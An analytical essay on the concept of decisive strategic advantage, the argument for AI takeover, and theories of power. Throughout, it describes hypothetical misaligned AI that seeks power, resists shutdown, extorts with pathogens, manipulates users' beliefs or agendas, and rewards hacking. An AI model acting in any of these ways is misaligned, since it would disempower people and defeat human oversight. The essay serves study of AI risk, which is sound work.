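# Decisive strategic advantage and what it means for AI to dominate

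## What a decisive strategic advantage is and what argument it serves

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" (DSA) in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). He defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination, according to *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), part of an online reading guide to the book. Bostrom asked whether a single AI project could decide the future for everyone, and his answer depended on how far ahead of the rest the leading project was. The faster AI rises from human level to far beyond it, the larger the lead that a given head start produces. A project that begins its rise shortly after the leader may still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

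Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, place it above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. They suggest that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

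*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), written some years before the book, describes a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine whose presence people hardly noticed. A DSA is one party's position relative to others, whereas a singleton is a condition of the whole world. The holder of a DSA might create a singleton by stopping everyone else from catching up, and Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely to do this than a human group. States could also form a singleton by agreement, without any of them ever having a DSA.

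Much of the worry about DSAs concerns misaligned AI, meaning an AI system with goals its developers did not intend and would not endorse. Training can produce unwanted behaviour by accident. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system that was rewarded for points in a boat-racing game and kept earning them by steering in circles instead of racing. Takeover means AI systems actively seizing power in a way that disempowers humanity. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes it from people using AI to seize power and from people slowly losing influence in a world that AI has made too complex for them to control.

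The concept moved from AI risk into state strategy largely through *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He argued that superintelligence would give a state a decisive edge even over nuclear-armed rivals. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this view the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Also in 2024, a US commission on relations with China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's more recent declaration that whoever wins AI wins.

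### The argument for AI takeover

Within AI risk, the concept belongs to an argument that in its standard form has five steps:

1. Some AI system, or some group of AI systems, will be able to take over.
2. It will have goals that a takeover would serve.
3. It will therefore try to take over.
4. It will succeed.
5. The result will be a catastrophe for humanity.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives a compact version of the argument. The first premise is that an AGI can dominate humanity, the second is that it has good instrumental reason to do so, and the conclusion is that it will. The usual support for the second premise is the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that certain subgoals, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, help with a wide variety of final goals. Bales and colleagues give the example of an AI whose goal is to prove theorems, which could use money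 to hire research assistants or pay for computing. They also report the objection that the goals of future systems will not be a random draw from all possible goals, since people will shape them through design and training.

Premise 1 is that some AI will have a DSA, or something close to one. Premise 4 also uses the concept, and how much remains to be proved there depends on what it means for an AI to be "able" to take over. If it means that the AI would succeed if it tried, premise 4 follows from premises 1 and 3, but premise 1 becomes hard to establish. If it means only that the AI has some chance of succeeding, premise 1 is easier to defend, but premise 4 needs its own evidence. Premise 3 depends on the concept too, though less obviously, because an AI that expects to lose has a reason to wait, whatever its goals.

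Premise 2, by contrast, concerns goals alone. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) puts capability and goals on separate branches of a diagram, with catastrophe following if a superintelligence both gains a DSA over humanity and acts unsafely. The model also allows that others might deter an AI with both the advantage and unsafe goals, but the paper notes Bostrom's view that such an AI would be undeterrable. This arguably comes close to following from his definition of a DSA, because if others could still deter the AI from dominating them, its advantages would not be sufficient for complete domination.

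Premise 5, the step from an AI gaining power to humanity losing it, also needs an argument. Bales points out that much of the discussion has tried to show that AI systems might acquire vast power, but has neglected whether people would lose theirs as a result. A catastrophe also doesn't require domination, since an AI could kill millions of people without ruling anyone. For this reason, some writers prefer the weaker notion of a major strategic advantage.

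Bostrom reached premise 1 through a claim about speed. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his argument, breaks it into numbered propositions and includes his equation for the growth of a system's intelligence *I*:

dI/dt = O / R

Here *O* is optimisation power, the effort and skill that go into improving the system, and *R* is recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement. Once the AI itself supplies most of the effort, *O* rises with *I*. If *O* is proportional to *I* and *R* stays constant, growth is exponential, and if *R* falls, growth is faster still. Bostrom judged recalcitrance to be low for machine intelligence, so he expected an intelligence explosion, which would lead to a DSA and then to an AI that determines the fate of humanity. In this argument, the DSA links a technical claim about self-improvement to a claim about who governs. A critic can reject the argument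 by denying the explosion or by denying that intelligence, however great, converts into control.

The argument can also be made without a single dominant party. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues from six premises about what will happen by 2070: (1) people will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power with high impact (say, more than a trillion dollars of damage); (5) this will scale, in aggregate, to the permanent disempowerment of roughly all of humanity; and (6) this will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's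 long-term potential. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability conditional on the ones before it and multiplied them, arriving at about 5% in 2021, and raised the figure to more than 10% a year later. The fifth premise takes the place of the DSA in Bostrom's argument, since many systems could together disempower humanity even if none of them could do it alone.

All these versions share a loose notion of power. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that few of them include a detailed discussion of which notion they need. For instance, a leading formal result on power-seeking treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which an agent might want purely to help people.

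### AI capability in late 2026

AI systems now measurably speed up AI research. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates advanced AI, estimated that the developer Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave this as their main reason for bringing their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This means, roughly, AI that a company would choose on its own over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

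Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR's evidence covers the automation of AI research but not the progress from there to superintelligence. That progress may depend on data from other fields, which faster research inside a laboratory does not supply. Growth in the computing power available for experiments may also explain much of the acceleration. These doubts are reasonable, but people who doubt fast AI progress have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that almost everyone had expected slower progress, superforecasters most of all. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

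Forecasts of this kind concern what AI can do, but a DSA also depends on what everyone else can do, and the evidence on that is more mixed. In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a dissenting note to Grace's guide that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader objected that controlling the armies of the northern hemisphere might be enough, even without most of the world's output. Christiano allowed even then that very fast and surprising changes in capability could produce a DSA, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that he now sees a potential takeover by AIs within six to twelve months. Tadepalli, however, notes that many observers, Tadepalli included, had dismissed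 Google DeepMind's chances, but it roughly caught up with its rivals' public models within about half a year. A gap in unreleased models probably remains, but the recovery is some evidence against the idea that whoever automates research first becomes impossible to catch.

### The million-copy case

We can test the definitions on a hypothetical case. A company runs a million copies of its AI in its data centres, and each copy outperforms the best human specialists in research, hacking and persuasion. Two rival companies have systems that are six months behind. Governments still have their police, armies and nuclear weapons.

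In the million-copy case, whether "this AI has a DSA" is true depends on details that the sentence omits. Any claim of advantage needs to specify who holds it, over whom, to achieve what, with what probability, within what time, and what the holder would have to give up.

Whether an advantage is decisive depends partly on the opponent, which is easy to overlook. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which examines the race between states to build superintelligence, similarly argues that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage over nuclear powers only if it undermined their ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

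Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as one sufficient for complete world domination, but "sufficient" doesn't specify how likely success must be. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) is stricter, requiring effective countermeasures against all possible moves by opponents. That is close to requiring certainty, and probably no conqueror in history would have met the standard. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* sets a different aim, which is to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing one's own. The means are also unsettled, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an unanswered question whether a national project could gain a DSA through propaganda and persuasion, without any attack.

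The time available and the losses considered acceptable depend on who controls the superintelligence. A rogue employee might control it for a few hours and the officers behind a coup for a few days, so a plan that takes a year is useless to either. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* also describes a hypothetical pathogen that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few, an outcome that a terrorist group might find acceptable but a democracy could not.

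The table fills the blanks in two ways for the million-copy case.

| Blank | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | All million copies, acting as one | The copies as customers use them, each on a separate task |
| Over whom | Humanity with no other AI | Governments, with their weapons and the help of the rival systems |
| To achieve what | The final say over major political and economic decisions | Complete control of every country |
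| With what probability | Better than even | Near certainty |
| Within what time | Thirty years | One month |
| At what cost | Any, including the loss of most copies | No serious damage to the AI |

The sentence is true on the first reading, or at least anyone who accepts the description of the copies has little reason to deny it. It is false on the second, because within a month a government could cut power to the data centres, rival systems could help defenders find intrusions, and missile submarines would remain at sea. Changing one row may be enough to reverse the verdict. Grace notes that an AI's instances could together surpass the rest of humanity and still give no DSA, because different parties control them and they do not form a single strategic unit.

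Two people can therefore agree on every fact of the million-copy case and still disagree about whether the AI has a DSA. The takeover argument can go wrong if the meaning of "DSA" changes between premises. A writer might establish premise 1 by showing that an AI has better than even odds of defeating a humanity without AI over decades, and then rely on premise 4 as if they had shown that the AI could defeat armed states and rival AI systems almost at once.

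## Decisive and major strategic advantage

An AI could destroy civilisation without gaining control of the world. Suppose it launches an attack that kills most people but also wrecks the power stations and chip factories it depends on, so the AI perishes too. Nobody dominates the world afterwards, so the attack's success doesn't show that the AI had a DSA. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019) gives a case of this kind as the reason for defining a lower level of advantage. It would be hard to deny that the result was a catastrophe, but an argument about catastrophic risk that required a DSA would leave it out.

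By Sotala's definition, an AI has a major strategic advantage (MSA) if its "technological and other advantages" are great enough for it to pose a catastrophic risk to society. Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it could badly harm people's well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million of them, a threshold that comes from 2008 work by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. Ten million is about one in 800 people now alive, and fewer than died in either world war.

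How capable an AI must be to reach this level depends partly on the state of the world. Sotala points out that the skill in biological warfare needed to pose a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are. Faster vaccine production could therefore take an MSA away from an AI that had not changed. The phrase "pose a risk" is ambiguous, because whether someone poses a risk usually depends on what they are likely to do as well as on what they can do. Since Sotala defines an MSA as a level of advantages, it is best read as the capacity to cause a catastrophe, whether or not the AI wants to.

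Destroying, coercing and ruling take different abilities. Destruction requires a weapon and a way to deliver it. Coercion also requires victims who believe that the agent will strike if they refuse and hold back if they comply. A ruler has to get people or machines to carry out its decisions day after day, and find out when they don't. The EA Forum entry on DSA suggests that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction or the threat of it, and may require a position secure against any present or future attack.

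Military superiority has often failed to produce political control. In a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the examples of Vietnam and the Taliban. The United States lost to both despite its unquestioned technological dominance. These examples apply only partly to AI. American forces accepted limits on violence that a misaligned AI might ignore. They also relied on local officials whose loyalty they could not count on, whereas the AI in the million-copy case could staff an administration with its own copies.

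### Four test cases

The AI that wins its war and dies in it had a major advantage. It also had a decisive one if it could have taken over and survived, but chose a plan that destroyed it because its goals didn't require it to exist. An agent can have the capacity to dominate without using it. Sotala's example works only if mutual destruction was the best result the AI could achieve, because then its advantage was major but not decisive.

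An AI that holds a pathogen able to kill hundreds of millions of people, but has no officials, soldiers or robots, has a major but not a decisive strategic advantage. It could probably extort money or computing power, but the history of nuclear weapons suggests that there are limits to what threats of mass death can achieve. Once both sides have nuclear weapons, Winter-Levy explained, the outcome of a confrontation depends less on which side is stronger and more on which is willing to run the greater risk. States therefore resist demands that affect their territory or the survival of their regime. The United States has only limited leverage over Russia, even though its economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and its conventional forces are far superior. An AI that nobody could locate might do better, since its victims would have no target to threaten in return. But its threat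 would still be poorly suited to routine government, such as collecting taxes, because the AI would have to notice each act of evasion and decide whether to kill millions of people over it.

An AI that rules the whole world for a year, until people overthrow it, is harder to classify. Bostrom's definition includes no minimum duration, so on a literal reading the AI had a DSA, because its advantages were sufficient to achieve complete domination. But Bostrom wanted to know whether a single project could decide the future, and this AI controlled the world for only a year. Amadori and colleagues describe the holder of a DSA as able to maintain an unassailable world order, which this AI could not do. Their stricter reading is better for any argument that concludes with humanity's permanent disempowerment. On that reading, the AI had only a major strategic advantage. It meets the threshold for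 a major advantage because whoever commands the world's armies for a year is able to kill ten million people, even if this ruler killed nobody.

Sotala gives the example of a head of state with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal, who could start a third world war without superhuman intelligence. The leader of a large nuclear power therefore already has an MSA. This advantage comes mostly from holding an office, which the phrase "technological and other advantages" is broad enough to include. It is not decisive, because rivals could retaliate. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so an attacker that missed a single submarine would probably not win in any meaningful sense.

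### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

People who write about competition between states tend to draw the line at nuclear deterrence rather than at a number of deaths. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, separates two tiers of advantage that a state might gain from superintelligence. The lower tier, subnuclear dominance, is military superiority that leaves nuclear deterrence intact. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which restates the paper's case, describes new "superweapons" that would give a state stunning advantages on the battlefield. The higher tier, strategic monopoly, is complete power to shape the world's fate. In a conversation published by Lawfare, Hendrycks said that the state that built superintelligence first would "get to tell all the other countries what to do".

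A strategic monopoly is in effect a DSA held by a state. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks (2025) calls the main requirement for such a monopoly a high bar, because the state would probably have to undermine mutual assured destruction, where each side can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own.

Subnuclear dominance falls short of a DSA. The present American position towards Russia already resembles it, and has not let the United States govern Russia or dictate its policy. Subnuclear dominance also does not fit naturally on Sotala's scale. A state that could win any conventional war and the weaker nuclear power it could beat in such a war could both kill ten million people, so both have a major strategic advantage. Sotala's threshold measures how much harm a party could do, which is a poor guide to who would win.

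Some outcomes fall between the two tiers. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* considers whether China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that either the Communist Party had lost power altogether or China was no longer a great power. This would settle the contest between the two countries, but the United States might still be far from controlling the rest of the world. IAPS adds that no discrete threshold separates safety from defeat. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, and China would probably keep its position if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's.

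*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how a state might get from subnuclear dominance to something like a strategic monopoly. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker has to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost at once, and intercept whatever survives. Pimpale argues that cost, more than physics, has prevented this. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the rival can add missiles for a tenth of what it costs to stop them. AI that did most of the engineering might bring the interceptor down to $100,000 while the missile's cost stayed the same. The leading state could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with satellites and underwater drones to track submarines. Pimpale thinks that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s,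 and that the state would gain enormous leverage without firing a weapon, because it could credibly threaten to win almost any war.

Pimpale also estimates that accurate missiles with small warheads could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike to tens of thousands, far below Sotala's threshold of ten million. A state might therefore win a strategic monopoly through an attack that killed too few people to count as a catastrophe, or without attacking at all if its rivals saw that they would lose. The state would still have an MSA, since it could kill ten million people if it chose. An attacker may also kill an enormous number of people without gaining any power.

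Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, also of the Carnegie Endowment, doubt that any state could be confident enough to attempt a disarming strike. Nobody can rehearse one against the real target. Defenders also have cheap countermeasures, such as decoy launchers, netting over roads and recordings of submarine noise played underwater. A president would have to launch hundreds or perhaps thousands of nuclear weapons, trusting that an AI had found every target. This is a serious objection to the claim that a lead in AI brings a usable strategic monopoly. It is a weaker objection to Pimpale's point about leverage, because a rival that suspected it could be disarmed might make concessions even if the leading state privately had doubts.

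### Halting everyone else

Under the test proposed in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it could, by itself, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and could plausibly have the political will to do so. It need not kill or govern anyone. The proposal responds to Bostrom's vagueness about what would count as a singleton, and to changed expectations about the speed of AI progress. When Bostrom wrote, it seemed possible that an AI would go from human level to strong superintelligence within hours or weeks, and such an AI might have conquered the world immediately. If the same rise takes months or years, several projects may make it together, and none may get that far ahead. Even so, an actor that advances while its rivals stand still will eventually dominate them.

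The idea resembles the "pivotal act" described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which someone uses an aligned AI to halt all competing AI projects and so lock in a good future. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* defines a DSA in terms of stopping rival programmes, while Amadori and colleagues treat this as something the holder could do with its advantage.

This test is easier to apply than "complete world domination", since one can in principle check whether rival laboratories and chip factories are still making progress. It also gives clear results for the test cases. The AI that dies in its own attack fails because its development stops too, and the ruler overthrown after a year fails because the halt has to be permanent. A head of state with a nuclear arsenal also fails, because the arsenal doesn't stop rivals from making progress. The Soviet Union built a bomb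 while only the United States had one. The AI with the pathogen might pass if it could frighten every government into closing its laboratories, but it would need a way to detect any that continued in secret.

An actor could halt its rivals without ruling them, for example by forbidding advanced AI research everywhere while leaving each country's courts, taxes and elections alone. Readers of Grace's guide to *Superintelligence* argued about a similar case in 2014. One proposed that a singleton might have only the power to block dangerous evolutionary pressures. Another described an AI that left society alone but limited how powerful anyone else could become. Christiano replied to the first proposal that a singleton with such limited capacity would not be very important, and that he was unsure what it would even mean. I would not go that far, because a permanent limit on everyone else's technology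 would settle a great deal about the future, even if the party enforcing it never governed anyone.

Enforcing the ceiling would require inspectors in every laboratory and the means to punish any state that refused to admit them.

The definition also covers some arrangements that few people would call domination. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of an enforceable treaty that creates a shared international AI project and punishes countries that defect. The countries leading the project would together have a DSA. In Bostrom's terms, this looks more like a singleton that countries form by agreement, which does not require a DSA.

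The test is also harder to meet than it sounds. A nuclear power ordered to stop its research can still threaten to retaliate, and *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* acknowledges that a DSA has to defeat mutual assured destruction. The holder must ensure that the other side's leaders won't retaliate, that they can't, or that retaliation wouldn't hurt it significantly. The halt also has to last. RAND leaves open the question of when an early lead in AGI becomes an enduring constraint on rivals and when it erodes as they invest and imitate.

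### What a lower threshold does to the argument

Replacing a DSA with an MSA changes most of the five-step argument for takeover. The capability premise becomes much easier to defend, because an AI would no longer need to outmatch every government, and skill in one dangerous field might be enough. The premise that the AI will succeed becomes largely unnecessary, since a failed takeover attempt could still kill hundreds of millions of people before anyone contained it.

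The premise about goals becomes harder to defend, because instrumental convergence gives an AI much less reason to kill ten million people and then lose than to acquire power. Sotala answers that an AI might act on poor odds if it expected them to get worse, for instance because a rival AI was about to move first. The mass deaths would then be a by-product of a bid for power or autonomy. This is plausible, but it makes the argument depend on how the AI judges its prospects, which can't be inferred from its final goals.

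Replacing a DSA with an MSA also weakens the conclusion. A misaligned AI with a DSA threatens humanity's control over its whole future, while one with an MSA threatens a disaster on the scale of a world war, from which humanity might recover. Showing that AI systems will have MSAs gives a strong reason for better biological defences and tighter security around dangerous systems, but it does not show that AI will take over.

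The label "major strategic advantage" (MSA) alone establishes little about danger, because it covers a wide range of cases. All four test cases qualify, including the head of state, and several living politicians may already have MSAs. A critic could object that an AI with an MSA is therefore no cause for alarm, but another holder could still add danger. Few people have authority over large nuclear arsenals, and they depend on officers to carry out their orders and on rivals not to retaliate. A misaligned AI might face neither restraint, and if its abilities were easy to copy, the number of holders could grow quickly.

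The category also groups together dissimilar scenarios. One of Sotala's examples of an MSA is a gradual takeover, in which companies and governments hand over one function after another until AI systems make all the decisions. Those systems would certainly be able to kill ten million people, but humans would also have stopped governing, which makes the scenario closer to domination than to a pandemic or a war.

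Sotala's main defence of the lower threshold is that lesser catastrophes can lead to greater ones. A disaster that killed tens of millions could contribute to what Sotala calls global turbulence, a period in which existing institutions are challenged and coordination and long-term planning become harder. Another AI project might then go out of control and do more damage because the governments that should have contained it were too weak or distracted. In this way, an AI with only an MSA could help cause a permanent loss of human control that it could not have caused alone.

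This is a good reason to study MSAs, but it restores the stronger conclusion only if we add a premise about how societies respond to disaster. They might respond in the opposite way. An AI attack that killed ten million people would remove most doubts about the danger, and governments that had refused to restrict AI development might agree to do so within weeks. Which response is more likely would depend on the kind of damage, because governments could act on the warning after a pandemic that left them and communications intact, but not after a war that destroyed both.

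## What political scientists mean by power

Political theorists distinguish power over other people from the power to do things, but arguments about AI takeover often conflate the two. Power-over is the capacity to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. Power-to is the capacity to bring about a range of outcomes, whether or not anyone else loses by it. An AI that invents new medicines could have a great deal of power-to without having power over anyone.

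### Power over people and power to do things

According to Who Rules America's *Studying Power*, Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology, understood power as the chance of getting one's way even when others resist. Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) dropped the reference to resistance and said that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who sends traffic left or right when it would normally go straight does have power over the drivers.

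Dahl turned this comparison into a measure. If *w* is something A does and *x* is B's response, the amount of A's power is the difference that *w* makes to the probability of *x*:

M = P(x | w) − P(x | not w)

Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. His professor threatens to fail him if he doesn't read it, and the chance rises to 99%. The professor's power over the student's holiday reading, M, is the difference, 0.98. If the threat made no difference, M would be zero. M is negative when a request makes the outcome less likely, as when a son who might otherwise have mowed the lawn always goes swimming if his father asks him to mow it.

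An AI that stole a hospital's patient records and threatened to publish them unless the managers paid would have power over the managers equal to how much the threat raised the probability that they paid. But obedience alone is poor evidence of power. If a ministry follows an AI adviser's recommendations 99% of the time, but would have chosen the same policies without it, the AI has almost no power over the ministry. Observers can also overlook someone who does have power. Dahl described a company president who announces every new policy and is obeyed immediately, but an investigator then finds that the head of sales proposed each policy first. An official who signs whatever an AI drafts may be in the same position as that president.

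Other theorists define power as an ability. Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as the present means to obtain some future good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, Hanna Pitkin noted that the word is related to the French *pouvoir*, to be able, and concluded that power is whatever makes someone able to do something. An AI that could design a better battery, build the factory and run it would have power in this sense, even if it didn't change what anyone else did.

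Among humans, the power to do things and power over people usually come together, because people depend on one another. Someone who wants to build a dam has to get thousands of others to work on it. The political theorist Pamela Pansardi has stressed this interdependence. In *A response to Pamela Pansardi*, Morriss replies that it is an important fact about society but doesn't change the concept of power, which is still about ability. AI may make this dispute matter in practice. An AI with its own robots could build the dam without commanding anybody, so we can't assume that its power over people would grow along with its power to do things.

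### Agendas and desires

Dahl's definition is easiest to apply where people openly disagree. In a study of New Haven, Connecticut, published in 1961, he and his colleagues looked at whose preferences prevailed on important local issues. Different groups won on different issues, and he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Bachrach and Baratz wrote in *Decisions and Nondecisions* that research on local politics was confused about the nature of power. They had already objected that studies like Dahl's missed the issues that never came up for decision. Powerful people can keep a grievance from reaching a vote by censoring it, manipulating procedure or refusing the complainants a hearing.

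AI systems already do something similar on a small scale. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that they screen job applicants and curate information with little human involvement. A manager can choose freely among the five candidates an AI puts forward, but the AI has already rejected everyone else. An AI that sorted a parliament's correspondence and drafted its timetable might be able to prevent a vote on any proposal to restrict AI.

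The social theorist Steven Lukes added a third form of power, which works by shaping what people want. People with this power may not need to win an argument or suppress one, because those subject to it see the existing order as natural or even good for them. A chatbot with a billion users might have this kind of power if it slanted its answers slightly over many years, until most of its users thought that AI systems should make the important decisions. Dahl's definition can cover this case, since it doesn't specify how A changes B's behaviour. But this form of power is hard to detect, because when people accept a situation, an observer can't easily tell whether they have thought it over or whether someone has shaped their desires.

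Apparent acceptance can also be pretence. The political scientist James Scott studied slavery, serfdom and untouchability, and argued that oppressed people often act out consent in public while resisting in private. An AI that could read everyone's private messages would make such resistance much harder.

A test that counted only military victory as a DSA would miss an AI that controlled which questions governments considered or what their citizens wanted.

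### Resources and results

In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin insisted that a claim about power should state or at least imply its scope and its domain. The scope is what an actor can get others to do, and the domain is who those others are. "The United States is powerful" leaves out both. Dahl had made a related point about comparing power. He could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers near his office from overstaying the parking limit. He thought it impossible to say who had more power, because no single scale combines the number of people affected, the kind of response and the change in probability.

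Analysts who ignore scope and domain run into what Baldwin called the paradox of unrealized power, in which a country with overwhelming resources fails to get its way. Baldwin thought the country's resources were more often unsuited to the task than badly used, which is the common explanation. In his words, it had "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons may deter a nuclear attack, but they could not rescue the *Pueblo*, an American naval ship that North Korea seized in 1968. Nuclear weapons are a hindrance to a country that wants one of its citizens elected Secretary-General of the United Nations.

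Baldwin preferred this explanation partly because the alternative, blaming clumsy or timid leaders, can excuse any failure, so no outcome would count against the original estimate of the country's strength. He criticised a formula by Ray Cline, a former senior official of the Central Intelligence Agency, which added scores for a country's population and territory, its economy and its armed forces, then multiplied the total by a score for strategy and will. The figures Cline published in 1975, 16 years before the Soviet Union dissolved, gave the United States 35 units of power and the Soviet Union 67.5.

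Morriss calls reducing power to resources the "vehicle fallacy". Dowding replies that this is not a fallacy if we measure a person's resources relative to other people's. For example, a million dollars buys less influence in a city of billionaires.

People who argue that AI will bring a DSA often cite resources, such as computing power, the number of copies a company can run or scores on ability tests. Their argument also requires that an AI could convert these resources into control over almost anyone on almost any matter. In Baldwin's terms, they are claiming that intelligence is highly fungible, meaning that, like money, it can be used for many different purposes. He thought political resources were much less fungible than money, and placed the burden of proof on anyone who said otherwise.

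Superintelligence may be the best candidate for an exception. A stock of missiles can't be converted into a persuasive speech or a vaccine, but an AI that was good at everything could produce all three. It could also choose its contests, so it would less often have the wrong resources for the one it was in. Even so, anyone who claims that an AI would have this power still has to show it separately for each thing the AI is supposed to control. The million copies in our test case might well be able to shut down a country's electricity but not to govern the country.

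### From AI gaining power to humans losing it

The simplest argument for the step from AI gaining power to humans losing it, as Bales sets it out, goes roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will gain power.
2. Whenever one party gains power, another party loses it.
3. So others will lose power, and humans will probably be among them.

The second premise is true of illegitimate power over others, since a person can hold such power only if someone else is subject to it, but it is false of power-to. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more than before, and the patients who recover can also do more. The first premise is usually supported by instrumental convergence, which concerns power-to, the means to achieve almost any goal. The argument therefore establishes that AI systems will gain power-to but treats this as a gain in power-over, so its conclusion does not follow.

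To repair the argument, one has to say what humans would lose and how. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss:

- **Domination** means that AI systems have illegitimate power over humans. Some power over others is legitimate. A good basketball coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but does so with their consent and for their benefit.
- **Incapacitation** means that people lose the ability to build a good daily life, with food, shelter, friendships and worthwhile things to do.
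- **Disenfranchisement** means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A human dictator would not disenfranchise humanity in this sense, because a human would still be deciding.

These losses can occur separately. Bales describes a future in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would be disenfranchised because it would have no say in most of what happened, but nobody would have to go hungry or take orders.

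Domination may not require the AI to do anything. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that anyone who can interfere in another person's life at will dominates that person, even without ever interfering. A slave whose kind master never gives an unwelcome order is still dominated. On this view, an AI with a DSA would dominate humanity from the day it gained the advantage, however well it behaved. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, argues that we should want to avoid domination by AI even if the AI never interferes. Bales thinks this kind of domination would probably exist once AI systems were capable and numerous enough and controlled the main military and economic systems. One exception would be a world in which some AI systems cared about humans and built institutions that limited what any AI could do to people.

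If Pettit is right, the takeover argument no longer has to show that the AI would want to take over, would try to or would succeed, because people would lose their independence as soon as the AI was able to rule them. But this conclusion is weaker than the one most writers on takeover want to reach. Living at the mercy of a benevolent AI is a real loss of freedom, but it is hard to consider it as bad as extinction.

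Bales therefore concentrates on AI systems that actively use power over humans, and considers two reasons they might want it. They could put people to work on the AIs' goals, or stop people from shutting the AIs down or building a competitor. Both reasons apply only within a limited range of ability, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone". An AI below this range is too weak to gain power over people, and one above it has little use for human labour and little to fear from human resistance.

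If AI improves gradually, some systems will probably pass through this zone. But the zone might not exist, because any AI able to control humanity might also be able to do without people. Or an AI might pass through it quickly, ruling people for a while and then having no more use for them. Uneven abilities would make the zone wider. An AI that was far better than people at hacking and persuasion but had few robots could gain power over people and still need them to repair its electrical lines. This seems likely for at least some years, since software can spread faster than factories can build machines.

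Even inside the zone, an AI would have a reason to use force only if force worked better than trade. People might retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, or find allies among rival systems.

The other repair is to argue that an agent that gains power-to may harm others without ruling them, through how it gets resources or what it does with them. A new mining technique might increase the supply of metal for everybody, but land and easily mined ore are limited, and an AI that takes them leaves less for people. This argument applies even to an AI far above the Goldilocks zone, which neither needs humans nor fears them. In the extreme case Yudkowsky describes, the AI uses up everything, including the atoms in human bodies.

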